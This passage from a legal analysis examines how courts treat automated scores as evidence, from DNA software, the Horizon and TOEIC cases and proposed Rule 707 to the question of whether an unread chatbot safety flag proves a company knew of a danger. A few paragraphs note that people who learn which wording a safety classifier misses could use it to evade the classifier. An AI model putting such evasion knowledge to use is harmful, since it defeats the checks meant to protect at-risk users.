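In a 2021 draft review, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) raised a concern about the lack of "established and accepted criteria" for complex mixtures with little DNA, but it dropped that passage from the final version in December 2024. NIST still found too little public data for outsiders to assess the programs independently. Bove held that this gap did not make TrueAllele inadmissible.

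Court approvals of TrueAllele provide less independent support than their number suggests. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than fifty rulings that admitted the software and nine appeals that upheld its reliability. The *Pickett* judges called an earlier run of such rulings a "house of cards" because many relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision that rested on two studies, both co-written by Perlin. Rulings that rely on one another cannot count as separate confirmations, just as repeated classifier flags on one user cannot.

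### Should a company be able to keep its code secret?

The law professor Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that companies should have no special trade-secret privilege in criminal trials. Trade-secret law exists to stop business rivals from taking valuable information, and a defendant is rarely a rival. A judge can bar the defence from using the code outside the trial. A privilege could keep evidence from someone facing prison, and companies have a strong incentive to claim it too broadly. Tashea makes a similar argument in *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, using Chubbs's experience as an example.

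Perlin answered that validating the software means checking whether its results are reliable, not reading its code. He also warned that competitors could profit if the code leaked. The second argument is weakened by the fact that STRmix's developers let defence experts inspect its code under a confidentiality agreement, and STRmix still became the market leader.

His first argument is better, but it doesn't justify secrecy, because a judge could agree that tests are more informative than code and still let a defendant see both. Tests can also miss a hidden rule that someone reading the code might find in an afternoon. If the rule distorts one result in 1,000, a tester who tries 1,000 random samples has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once, and needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance. The tester must then notice the error, which is difficult when nobody knows the right ratio, since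 a result of 200 looks no more suspicious than a result of 20.

### Inspecting a neural classifier

A New Jersey ruling on face recognition is closer to the problem of safety classifiers, because modern face recognition also uses neural networks. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey detectives investigating a robbery sent surveillance footage to the New York police. A New York detective ran a face recognition search on a still image from the footage and offered Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him out of a set of photographs. The Appellate Division relied on *Pickett* and ruled that he was entitled to information about the search, including the software's error rates and any editing of the image. The match was only a lead, but the witnesses' identifications followed from it. If a classifier's flag on a chatbot account led to a police visit, the account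 holder could make a similar argument about the flag.

Reading the code would help such a person less than it helped the defendants in the FST cases. Singh and Devi's *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) notes that even the designers of neural networks often struggle to understand them. Having the weights would still help, because an expert could then run the model privately as many times as necessary.

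Besides rescoring the disputed messages, the expert could edit them to find out what the classifier responds to. For the invented Tuesday message, which scored 0.62, the expert could try "My exams finish on Friday, so nobody will have to worry about me after that." If this also scored about 0.62, the classifier would seem to be responding to the phrase regardless of context.

Measuring error rates takes far more tests. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a detector catches 90% of at-risk users and that 0.15% of users are at risk. If it wrongly flags 5 of 500 harmless users in a test, its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%, and the chance that any one flag is right would be between 6% and 29%. If it wrongly flags 100 of 10,000, the chance that a flag is right narrows to between 10% and 14%. A company that allowed an expert only a few hundred queries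 would therefore make the inspection far less useful.

FST's hidden rule was in ordinary code, and the software around a classifier might have similar rules that ignore repeated flags or exempt certain accounts. Testing the neural network alone would not reveal them, so *Pickett*'s list of documents is also useful for classifiers.

Some obstacles in the DNA cases would not arise in a lawsuit against a chatbot company. New York prosecutors could say that they did not have TrueAllele's code, but OpenAI controls its own classifiers. Civil courts have also long protected trade secrets while letting the other side's experts examine them.

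Safety classifiers raise one concern that DNA software does not. Someone who learns exactly which wording a classifier misses can use that wording to evade it, whereas people cannot change their DNA to avoid a match. This is a good reason to keep detailed test results under seal and to restrict who runs the tests, but a weak reason to refuse access to an expert who is already bound by a court order.

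## Can a score be admitted without an expert to explain it?

Experts are expensive, and a score looks simple enough to show a jury without one. In the invented example of the Tuesday message, which scored 0.62 for self-harm intent three days before its sender harmed himself, his family might offer the company's own log of that score. Or they might offer a printout from a public classifier that his mother ran on the message afterwards. Whether either document can be admitted without an expert depends mostly on what the family wants it to prove.

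The rules below are federal. *Raine* is in a California state court, which applies the state's Evidence Code, but most of the same issues arise there.

### From relevance to unfair prejudice

Relevance is the easiest requirement to meet, since a flag on the message makes real intent somewhat more likely. The party offering the score must also authenticate it, which under Rule 901 means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the score is what the party says it is. An employee who keeps the company's logs could identify the entry for the Tuesday message, or the company could supply a written certificate under Rule 902(13). The mother could testify about what she pasted, when, and into which service.

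Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate a machine's output by describing the process and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The standard of proof is low, and a draft note in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) says that meeting it does not by itself show that the output is reliable enough to admit in place of an expert's opinion.

Hearsay is a statement a person made outside the courtroom that is offered as proof that what it says is true. Courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine that person. The federal definition covers only statements by people, so American courts mostly hold that a machine's output is not hearsay. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man charged with re-entering the country illegally said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors showed a Google Earth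 image with a pin marking the coordinates of the arrest. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that the pin was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, though a pin placed and labelled by hand would have been. The court treated any doubt about whether the program worked as a matter of authentication.

A logged score is like the automatic pin. The company could argue that the score summarizes human opinions, because people labelled the classifier's training examples, but none of those people saw the Tuesday message. A reviewer's note that the user "seems to be in immediate danger", however, was written by a person, so it is hearsay if someone offers it to prove the danger, unless an exception applies.

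Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, argued in *Machine Testimony* (2017) that this leaves a gap. The hearsay rule exists because people lie, speak ambiguously, misperceive and forget. Machines have similar faults, since a designer can build one to mislead, its output can be ambiguous, and its analysis can rest on bad data or a programming error. An oath and cross-examination would not address these faults. Roth proposed safeguards suited to machines, such as letting the other side test the machine before trial and disclosing its earlier outputs so that lawyers can look for inconsistencies. Her point about ambiguity applies especially to safety scores, because classifier publishers disagree about what the scores mean.

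Reliability is the hardest requirement. Under Rule 702, the side offering an expert must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. Judges often use the considerations listed in *Daubert*:

- whether anyone has tested the method;
- whether other specialists have reviewed it in print;
- its known or potential error rate;
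- whether standards control how people use it;
- whether the relevant specialists generally accept it.

Safety classifiers do fairly well on testing and peer review, since companies and academics test them constantly. The error rate is harder to establish, because it has to be measured at the threshold the company used and on messages like the ones in dispute, and OpenAI's published figures don't supply it. General acceptance depends on the task. Engineers widely accept classifiers for sorting messages for review, but that doesn't mean psychiatrists would accept one as a measure of a patient's intent.

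A court might admit a score even if its error rate is missing. The Sixth Circuit admitted a DNA result without the laboratory's false positive rate for similar samples, and left the omission to cross-examination. That works only if the witness can answer questions about error, which the mother can't do.

Finally, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of confusing or misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its probative value. Jurors may read 0.62 as a 62% chance of real intent, when only about 7% of this classifier's flags with scores between 0.5 and 0.8 are correct. The score also adds little to the message itself. The judge could exclude only the number and still let the family prove that the system flagged the message.

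### What the family wants the score to prove

If the family offers the score to show that the man was in danger, it serves as an expert opinion and should meet the same standard. The company's log and the mother's printout both raise this problem, but it is worse for the printout because the mother knows nothing about how the classifier works. Rule 701 bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions that depend on specialised knowledge, though she could answer that she is only reporting what the machine produced.

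Law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). A judge could still exclude such testimony under Rule 901(b)(9) or Rule 403, but the result would depend heavily on the judge. Bellin proposes using hearsay law to address the problem. The federal committee that drafts evidence rules doubts that this would work, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

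To prove that the company had notice, the family has to show that the log is genuine, when the system made the entry, and where the entry went. An engineer or a records manager can explain these things, so Rule 702 has little bearing on them. The company may still want an expert to tell the jury that only about 7% of flags with scores like this one are correct.

The rules on reliability fit least well when a plaintiff offers a score to show that the detector was bad. A family that relies on a score of zero for a photograph of a noose is arguing that the score was wrong, so requiring proof that it was reliable would make no sense. Instead, the demonstration has to be reliable, and whoever ran it should be able to show that the inputs and the model version matched the company's. Proving how often the detector fails would require an expert as well.

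Plaintiffs in the chatbot cases have one advantage because they are using the company's own tool against it. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them, and this includes statements by employees about their work. The hearsay rule therefore would not exclude a reviewer's note, even if plaintiffs offered it to prove danger, or a company blog post telling customers that the scores are calibrated.

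Rule 702 has no exception for a tool that the other side built. But a company that sells or recommends its classifier will find it awkward to tell a jury that the scores are meaningless. It can fairly reply that it built the classifier to sort millions of messages for review, not to assess one person's state of mind. The draft note in Furman's report lists "function creep", the use of a process for purposes its makers never intended, among the main problems with AI evidence.

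A company has less excuse for not calling an expert if it offers a low score in its own defence. It is asking the jury to accept its classifier's output as true, and it has the test results that would show how often low scores are wrong.

### The rise and stall of Rule 707

The mother's printout resembles the situation that led the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules to draft a new rule. The committee was concerned about witnesses who "pressed the button" on a program and have no idea how it works. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reports that the committee voted eight to one in favor of publishing a draft for comment, and the draft appeared in August 2025.

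Proposed Rule 707 applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert. If Rule 702 would have covered the same conclusion from a human witness, the judge could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", which would presumably have included a thermometer reading but plainly not a safety classifier's score.

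The rule would have covered a score offered to prove danger, because a psychiatrist who gave the same opinion would be an expert. It would probably not have covered a flag offered to prove notice, since the fact that a computer made a record on a certain date isn't an expert opinion.

The committee held two hearings and received 59 written comments by the deadline of February 16, 2026. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was far too broad because it might cover emails, faxes and copies of a phone's contents. They also found the exemption for simple instruments vague.

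Opponents also argued that the rule was unnecessary. One submission in U.S. Courts' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) said that parties were unlikely to offer AI output without an expert and that doing so would be risky. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already doing this, particularly in criminal cases.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) raised a different objection, warning that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Explaining how to admit AI output without an expert does invite people to try. By contrast, the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D Fellows Jr on Proposed FRE 707* records the group's support for the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to bypass the safeguards for human experts.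 The rule's effect depends largely on what judges would do without it. If they would exclude the mother's printout, Rule 707 could only help her, but if some would admit it after a few questions about how she made it, the rule would make it harder for her to use.

The Justice Department and the federal public defenders took opposite positions when the committee met on May 7, 2026. Elizabeth Shapiro, for the department, opposed adopting Rule 707. She thought the problem had not yet arisen in court and that judges could already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. She also worried about how the rule would treat common forensic tools that combine AI with other technology.

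Nicole Owens, a public defender from Idaho, told the committee that her colleagues were already seeing this evidence. She said that a mirror copy of a phone made with extraction software may need no expert, but that the output of an AI tool that finds patterns or infers relationships in the phone's contents is an opinion. The same distinction applies to the chatbot cases, where the chat log is the copy and the score is the opinion. Roth, who also attended, pointed out that under the current rules a judge could admit such an opinion through a lay witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny, which she called untenable.

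The committee preferred the second of three redrafts. That version replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines broadly enough to include safety classifiers, and drops the exemption for simple instruments. It also requires reasonable notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a low error rate.

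The draft note accompanying this version would help a judge assess a classifier score even if the rule never takes effect. It covers whether the training data represents the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. It also covers what records the system keeps or deletes and whether someone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable, though an expert can overcome this with evidence such as validation studies. Since nobody can fully trace how a neural classifier produces a score such as 0.62, the decision would normally depend on the validation evidence.

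*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, by the group Lawyers for Civil Justice, identifies a weakness in this version. The expert must satisfy the judge that a score is reliable but need not testify before the jury, so the score could reach jurors with nobody for the other side to cross-examine. The draft note recognises the problem and suggests that opponents could introduce contrary data or show that the machine has been inconsistent, much as Roth proposed. It also suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume a result is reliable just because a machine produced it.

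The committee decided not to republish the revised rule. Its members agreed unanimously to discuss it again at a mini-conference in the autumn, and their report to the June meeting of the Standing Committee, which oversees all the federal rules committees, recommended no action. The conference took place in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it opened with a panel on deepfakes. Deepfakes fall under a separate draft, Rule 901(c), which concerns whether a recording or document is genuine and would not address an accurate record of an unreliable score.

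The conference does not appear to have produced a revised Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the evidence committee, told members in May that a rule published in the summer of 2026 could not take effect until December 2028. On the same timetable, a revived rule published in the summer of 2027 could not take effect before December 2029, so the first federal trials over chatbot harm will probably take place under the existing rules.

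### England's presumption that computers work

American rules start by requiring the party offering machine output to prove something about it, while English criminal courts have started by assuming that the computer was working.

England once had a stricter rule. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it unless the party offering it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. In practice, these requirements were not very demanding. In *R v Shepherd*, the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working.

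The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It argued that section 69 did nothing about the most common source of error, people entering the wrong data, and that certifying large networks was becoming impractical. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, effective the following year. Courts then returned to an old presumption that mechanical instruments were working properly unless someone produced evidence that they weren't. The party relying on the computer had to prove that it worked only after such evidence appeared.

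The repeal came just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible and often prosecuted them itself. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data.

The presumption was very hard for these defendants to rebut, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have shown a fault. Seema Misra ran a branch in Surrey, and in 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000. Judges had refused her lawyers' requests for wider disclosure. Her expert could describe ways Horizon might have failed, but without fuller records he could not show that any had happened in her branch. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

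Alan Bates and more than 500 other subpostmasters sued the Post Office, and experts on both sides eventually studied Fujitsu's internal records of known errors. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in *Bates v Post Office* that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs could create false shortfalls. One bug recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash four times, which made a branch appear £24,000 short. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

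The presumption was only part of what went wrong. Many defendants pleaded guilty, and the Court of Appeal mainly criticised the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems it knew about. Keeping section 69 might not have protected the defendants, since Fujitsu employees vouched for the system in their witness statements anyway. A certificate is unreliable if the person signing it doesn't know about the faults or has a reason to play them down.

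In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice issued a call for evidence on replacing the presumption in criminal cases. The ministry wanted to separate ordinary digital material, such as text messages and photographs, from evidence that software generates. This is roughly Owens's distinction between the copy and the opinion. The call closed that April, and in the following months ministers said they were still studying the responses.

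California's presumption about computers is much narrower. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a case about a red-light camera, the state's highest court explained that the law presumes a printout accurately represents what the computer held, but does not presume that the information was correct. For the Tuesday message, that would establish only that the log contains 0.62.

The English presumption is broader but would settle little more. The invented classifier wrongly flags 50 harmless messages in every 1,000 even when it works as its makers intended, so an accused user could accept that the computer was working properly and still be right that the flag was false. Horizon's false shortfalls, by contrast, came from faults that a good enough investigation could find.

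After *Bates*, the barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists proposed a replacement that would suit both kinds of system. The party relying on a computer would first disclose its known errors, its audits and how its operators manage changes. If those documents raised doubts, that party would then have to prove the system reliable. For a safety classifier, the first stage could cover its error rates, failed tests and version history, which a company could hand over without revealing the model.

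## How have courts treated public bodies that relied on scores?

Like Horizon's subpostmasters, thousands of foreign students in Britain have struggled to get the records behind the accusations against them. The government cancelled their visas after an American testing company marked their test results "invalid" in 2014, and their appeals were still reaching the courts in 2025. Judges had to decide how far to trust an automated result whose error rate nobody had measured, and they would face the same problem with many safety scores.

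### The English-test cases

In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage from two centres that ran English tests for visa applicants. Candidates stepped aside while better speakers took the speaking test for them, and an invigilator read out the answers to multiple-choice questions. Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American non-profit, ran the test, called the Test of English for International Communication (TOEIC).

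ETS then searched its recordings of 66,471 tests, taken between 2011 and 2014, for voices that appeared under more than one candidate's name. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), its software matched 58,464 of them, or 88%. Two trained listeners checked each match independently and confirmed 58% of the matches. ETS also reclassified some results to fit the pattern at their test centre. It ended up with these verdicts on the UK tests:

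| Verdict | Tests | Share | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid: clear evidence of a repeated voice | 33,663 | 58% | The Home Office cancelled the visa |
| Questionable: weaker evidence, or a suspicious test centre | 22,476 | 39% | The visa stood, but extending it required a new test and an interview |
| Released | 2,222 | 4% | None |

The Home Office, which runs British immigration, sent five officials to ETS in June 2014 to learn about the method. None had expertise in voice recognition, and the department cancelled visas for two years before asking an expert how reliable the results were. By March 2019, about 7,200 people with a flagged test had left the country voluntarily, some perhaps for unrelated reasons, and officials had removed almost 2,500 more.

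Cheating certainly happened on a large scale, and criminal courts convicted 25 people involved in organising it. Of the invalid speaking tests, 92% had the marks of a fluent speaker, compared with 28% of those ETS cleared. The dispute is about how many honest candidates were among the 33,663.

### Where the 1% error rate came from

ETS had never used voice recognition on this test before, and it did not try the system on a control group of recordings known to be genuine, so two experts from one firm had to estimate the error rate from descriptions of the method.

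The National Union of Students hired Philip Harrison, who thought the software might misjudge 1% to 20% of recordings and the listeners up to 30%. He concluded that ETS could have misclassified up to 2,000 people. That is roughly 30% of 20% of the invalid results, so he seems to have assumed that the software's errors and the listeners' errors were independent.

The Home Office hired Peter French in 2016, and the Upper Tribunal quoted his conclusion in *Mohd Nawaz, R (on the application of) v The Secretary of State* (2017). The software had a 2% error rate in a pilot on a similar ETS test. French estimated that if the same rate applied to TOEIC, false positives would be "very substantially less than 1%" after the listeners had checked the matches. He based this partly on the listeners having rejected 42% of the matches, which he took to mean they were strict.

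The 42% does not establish this by itself. Suppose 2% of the software's 58,464 matches, or about 1,170, were false. If the listeners had rejected true and false matches equally often, 2% of the matches they confirmed would still be false. To get that share below 1%, they would have had to reject more than 70% of the false matches. Two listeners who had to agree may well have done that, but nobody seems to have tested them on TOEIC recordings with known answers.

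The rejections could also mean that the software did much worse on these recordings than in the pilot. In the extreme case, where every match the listeners rejected was false, they would still have wrongly confirmed about 2,700 matches if they caught 90% of the false ones. That is 8% of all the matches they confirmed. But the marks favour French's explanation. Candidates with questionable results also had unusually high marks, which suggests that many had used a proxy and the listeners gave them the benefit of the doubt.

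Harrison also objected that voice software makes more errors when its reference recordings differ in language or quality from the recordings it checks. He expected an expert to have a master's degree and ideally a year or two of forensic training, but ETS's listeners typically had two or three days' training and then some mentoring. He added that they took no notes, so nobody can check how they reached their conclusions.

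The National Audit Office found that about 100 invalid speaking tests had marks below the level required for study, which is odd if a paid proxy took them. (The Home Office replied that some visas needed only a low mark.) In 17% of the 385 appeals that the Home Office had lost by September 2016, or about 65, the candidate proved that they had not cheated. An error rate of 1% would mean only about 340 wrong results in total, and most of the accused had not yet had an appeal. Some of those 65 judgments may have been too generous, but the figure suggests that "very substantially less than 1%" was an optimistic estimate.

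### From "multiple frailties" to "amply sufficient"

The Home Office must prove deception on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard. Judges usually divide the question into three stages. First, the department must produce enough evidence to require an answer from the candidate. The candidate must then give an innocent explanation that is at least minimally plausible. If the candidate does, the department must prove that the explanation is probably false.

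In *SM and Qadir* (McCloskey, 2016), the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, ruled that the department had passed the first stage against two candidates but failed the last. The department's general evidence had "multiple frailties", and the candidates had given their own evidence.

Six years later, the Upper Tribunal's *DK and RK* (2022) found the department's evidence, which had grown in the meantime, "amply sufficient" to prove cheating unless a candidate could offer something credible against it. The judges accepted that the false positive rate might be 1%, or even 3%, but saw no basis for a higher figure. (They attributed the 1% estimate to Harrison, apparently by mistake, since *Nawaz* quotes it from French.)

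The judges relied heavily on the background of fraud. They would normally require a lot of proof that a respected company's test centre had faked a result, but they required less here because criminal trials had shown that both candidates' centres were "fraud factories". This is the base-rate reasoning described earlier, without numbers, and it is weaker for a centre where few people cheated.

The rate of cheating at a given centre is also uncertain. The Home Office's lawyer told the first candidate, DK, that 20 of the 27 people in his session had used a proxy, a figure that presumably came from ETS's results. A spreadsheet found on the centre's computer provided evidence that did not depend on voice recognition. It had a second name, probably a proxy's, beside 145 of 795 tests (18%), though the list may have been incomplete.

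Neither candidate claimed that the voice on the recording was theirs. If they were honest, someone must have attached the wrong recordings to their names, and the judges could see no reason why anyone would. A corrupt centre would make sure to credit a proxy's test to the customer who had paid for it. It would also have no reason to secretly help an honest candidate pass, since candidates who fail pay to take the test again.

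The candidates' accounts were poor. DK said he had wanted a test centre that was easy to reach, but he lived in Abbey Wood, in south-east London, and took the test in Watford, on the other side of the city. The second candidate, RK, had applied for a visa with a mark that was too low. Someone later sent the Home Office a better result in her name, and she said she knew nothing about it.

The decision against these two candidates is convincing, but the general rule is harder on anyone who was wrongly accused. If 3% of the invalid results were wrong, that would be about 1,000 tests, and the evidence on each would be "amply sufficient" until the candidate found evidence to rebut it.

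### The critics' reply

Critics of the evidence have focused on whether each recording was matched to the right person. ETS converted the audio files several times for its software, and the converted files contain no data linking them to the originals. Peter Sommer, an expert witness for candidates, told members of Parliament that it was unsafe to base a decision on these files alone. He also accepted that he had found no mix-up and that an accidental one was very unlikely.

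Candidates have also argued that a test centre could have used a proxy in another room without their knowledge. In *Varkey and Joseph* (2024), the tribunal accepted that there was evidence of such "hidden rooms", but found that centres had generally colluded with the candidate, which was simpler.

The critics' best argument is about access to evidence. Md Aktaruzzaman, from Bangladesh, took a TOEIC speaking test in June 2012 and got full marks, but ETS later declared the result invalid. His lawyers sent ETS 34 questions about how it had handled and stored the recordings. ETS answered none of them, and its solicitors pointed out that ETS was not a party to the case. The Upper Tribunal (2025) agreed that this left him in a difficult position, because the Home Office itself had only the word "invalid" on the spreadsheet. It still dismissed his appeal, reasoning that evidence nobody had seen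 could not help either side.

He had to rely on his memory of a test he had taken more than twelve years before his last hearing, and the judge counted the vagueness of that memory against him. A good point in his favour was that he had passed a speaking test earlier that spring, and had to repeat it only because he had failed the writing test paired with it. The Upper Tribunal wrote that it might not have reached the same conclusion as the judge, but that the judge was entitled to reach it.

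The tribunal had itself compared the students' position with that of the subpostmasters accused because of Horizon. The comparison is fair on access to evidence but weaker on reliability. Many Horizon prosecutions rested on little beyond the computer's figures, while the English-test cases also involve undercover footage, criminal convictions and recordings of someone else's voice. But in *DK and RK* the judges also thought it "inconceivable" that ETS would keep its worldwide business if it mixed up candidates' tests, and people could have said much the same of Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier.

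Candidates can now contest the result more easily than at first. Many could originally appeal only from abroad. The Court of Appeal accepted this in 2015 but rejected it in December 2017, because a fair hearing had to include their spoken evidence. ETS did not release recordings at first but now does on request. The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service caseworker guidance* (2020), last updated in April 2026, includes instructions for officials to get the recording when they are minded to refuse an application. A candidate who recognises their own voice has an excellent defence, but a stranger's voice shows only that either a proxy took the test or ETS has the wrong file.

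### Other evidence beside the score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a score that predicts reoffending. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company behind COMPAS kept its formula secret.

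The court let judges keep using COMPAS but required a written warning with each report. The warning must cover the secrecy of the formula, the scores' basis in group data and not individual data, and studies suggesting that the program overrates the risk of minority offenders. It must also explain that nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population and that its developers did not design it for sentencing. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Loomis lost because his judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

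These limits are weaker than they look. A judge can always say afterwards that the other evidence was enough, and nobody can check. The warning also contains no error rates, so judges know to be careful but not how much to discount the score. A jury that heard only that a safety classifier "may be inaccurate" would have the same problem.

A dispute involving an AI-text detector, which estimates whether a person or a chatbot wrote a text, shows how independent evidence strengthens a case. In *Harris v. Adams* (2024), parents asked a federal court in Massachusetts to undo a public high school's punishment of their son for using AI in a history project. Turnitin's commercial detector had flagged his work. But the school hardly needed the detector, because he had cited books that did not exist and a log showed that he had spent about 52 minutes in the document, while his classmates had spent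 seven to nine hours in theirs. The court refused to intervene.

### A person who can depart from it

The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. People must have safeguards in all three cases. When the basis is a contract or consent, these include the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

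SCHUFA, a German company, sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe her a proper explanation, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

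Under the ruling, it matters how often people depart from a score. ETS's listeners rejected 42% of the software's matches, so they were not just approving its results, but the Home Office officials who received the word "invalid" had no way to disagree with it. The same test would suit a chatbot company's reviewers. Only about one in seven of the hypothetical classifier's flags is right, so a reviewer who upheld nearly all of them would probably be deferring to the classifier. If platforms suspend accounts almost automatically based on safety scores bought from another company, European users might argue that the seller is making the decision, at least where losing the account affects them seriously enough.

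In January 2026, a New York court dealt with a case in which human review had failed. Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University, had submitted an essay that Turnitin's detector scored as 100% AI-generated. He denied using AI, and his parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave a 0% chance that AI had written it. The university's academic integrity officer found him responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor who had reported Newby then wrote that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, and he encouraged Newby to object again. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal.

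In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Supreme Court, Nassau County, 2026), Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding against Newby and ordered the university to clear his record. The professor's email had undermined the accusation, and the officer had not considered the results from the other detectors. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and his appeal was inadequate because it went to the person who made the original decision.

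The judge did not rule on whether Turnitin's detector is accurate. Nobody gave an error rate for any of the three detectors, so the two 0% results were no better proof than the 100% result, but such a sharp disagreement should have led someone to look for other evidence. Because Adelphi is a private university, the court could ask only whether it had acted arbitrarily or broken its own rules. A chatbot company that publishes an appeals process may face a similar argument under contract law if the person who hears the appeal considers only the flag.

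### A way to contest the result

Houston's public school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it aimed to dismiss teachers who scored badly. Teachers could not check their scores. SAS kept its method secret, and the teachers' expert, who had limited access to it, could not reproduce the scores. The district did not check the scores either, and correcting one teacher's score could change the scores of others.

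In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge rejected the teachers' argument that using such scores was irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use fairly crude tools. But he allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, since teachers who cannot verify a score cannot meaningfully challenge a dismissal based on it. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

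The judge also suggested a remedy that would avoid long disputes like those over DNA software. If a public body can't reveal how a score is calculated, a court can bar it from using the score for serious decisions without making the company disclose its secrets. This is harder when the score is evidence of a crime and the prosecution has little else, but a school district can judge teachers in other ways.

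In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to know, in concise and intelligible terms, how the system had used her personal data to reach its result. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

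A company could explain a safety flag in the same way. If a classifier scored a user's whole account, the company could remove the messages one at a time, rescore the account each time, and tell the user which ones had raised the score above the threshold. A novelist could then point out that they all came from the same chapter. This would reveal much less about how to evade the classifier than its code or weights would, though a user who received many explanations could still learn which wording to avoid.

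## Does an automated flag prove that the company knew?

A flag that nobody opened is weak proof that a company knew of a danger, but it can be strong proof that the company should have known. In the invented case of the Tuesday message, no employee opened the flag before the user harmed himself. The flag would help his family with a negligence claim, but much less with a claim that requires proof that the company knew of the danger.

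### What each claim requires

Courts distinguish several things that people loosely call knowledge:

- Actual knowledge means being aware of a fact.
- Constructive knowledge means that someone would have been aware of the fact if they had taken reasonable care. The law then treats them as if they had known.
- Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding a fact. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court ruled that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Courts treat this as equivalent to actual knowledge.
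- Foreseeability is broader. It asks whether a reasonable person would have expected this general kind of harm, even if they knew nothing about the particular user.

Many of the lawsuits over ChatGPT rely on California law, which sets roughly these requirements:

| Claim | What the company must have known | How much an unread flag helps |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | That this kind of harm was foreseeable | Considerably |
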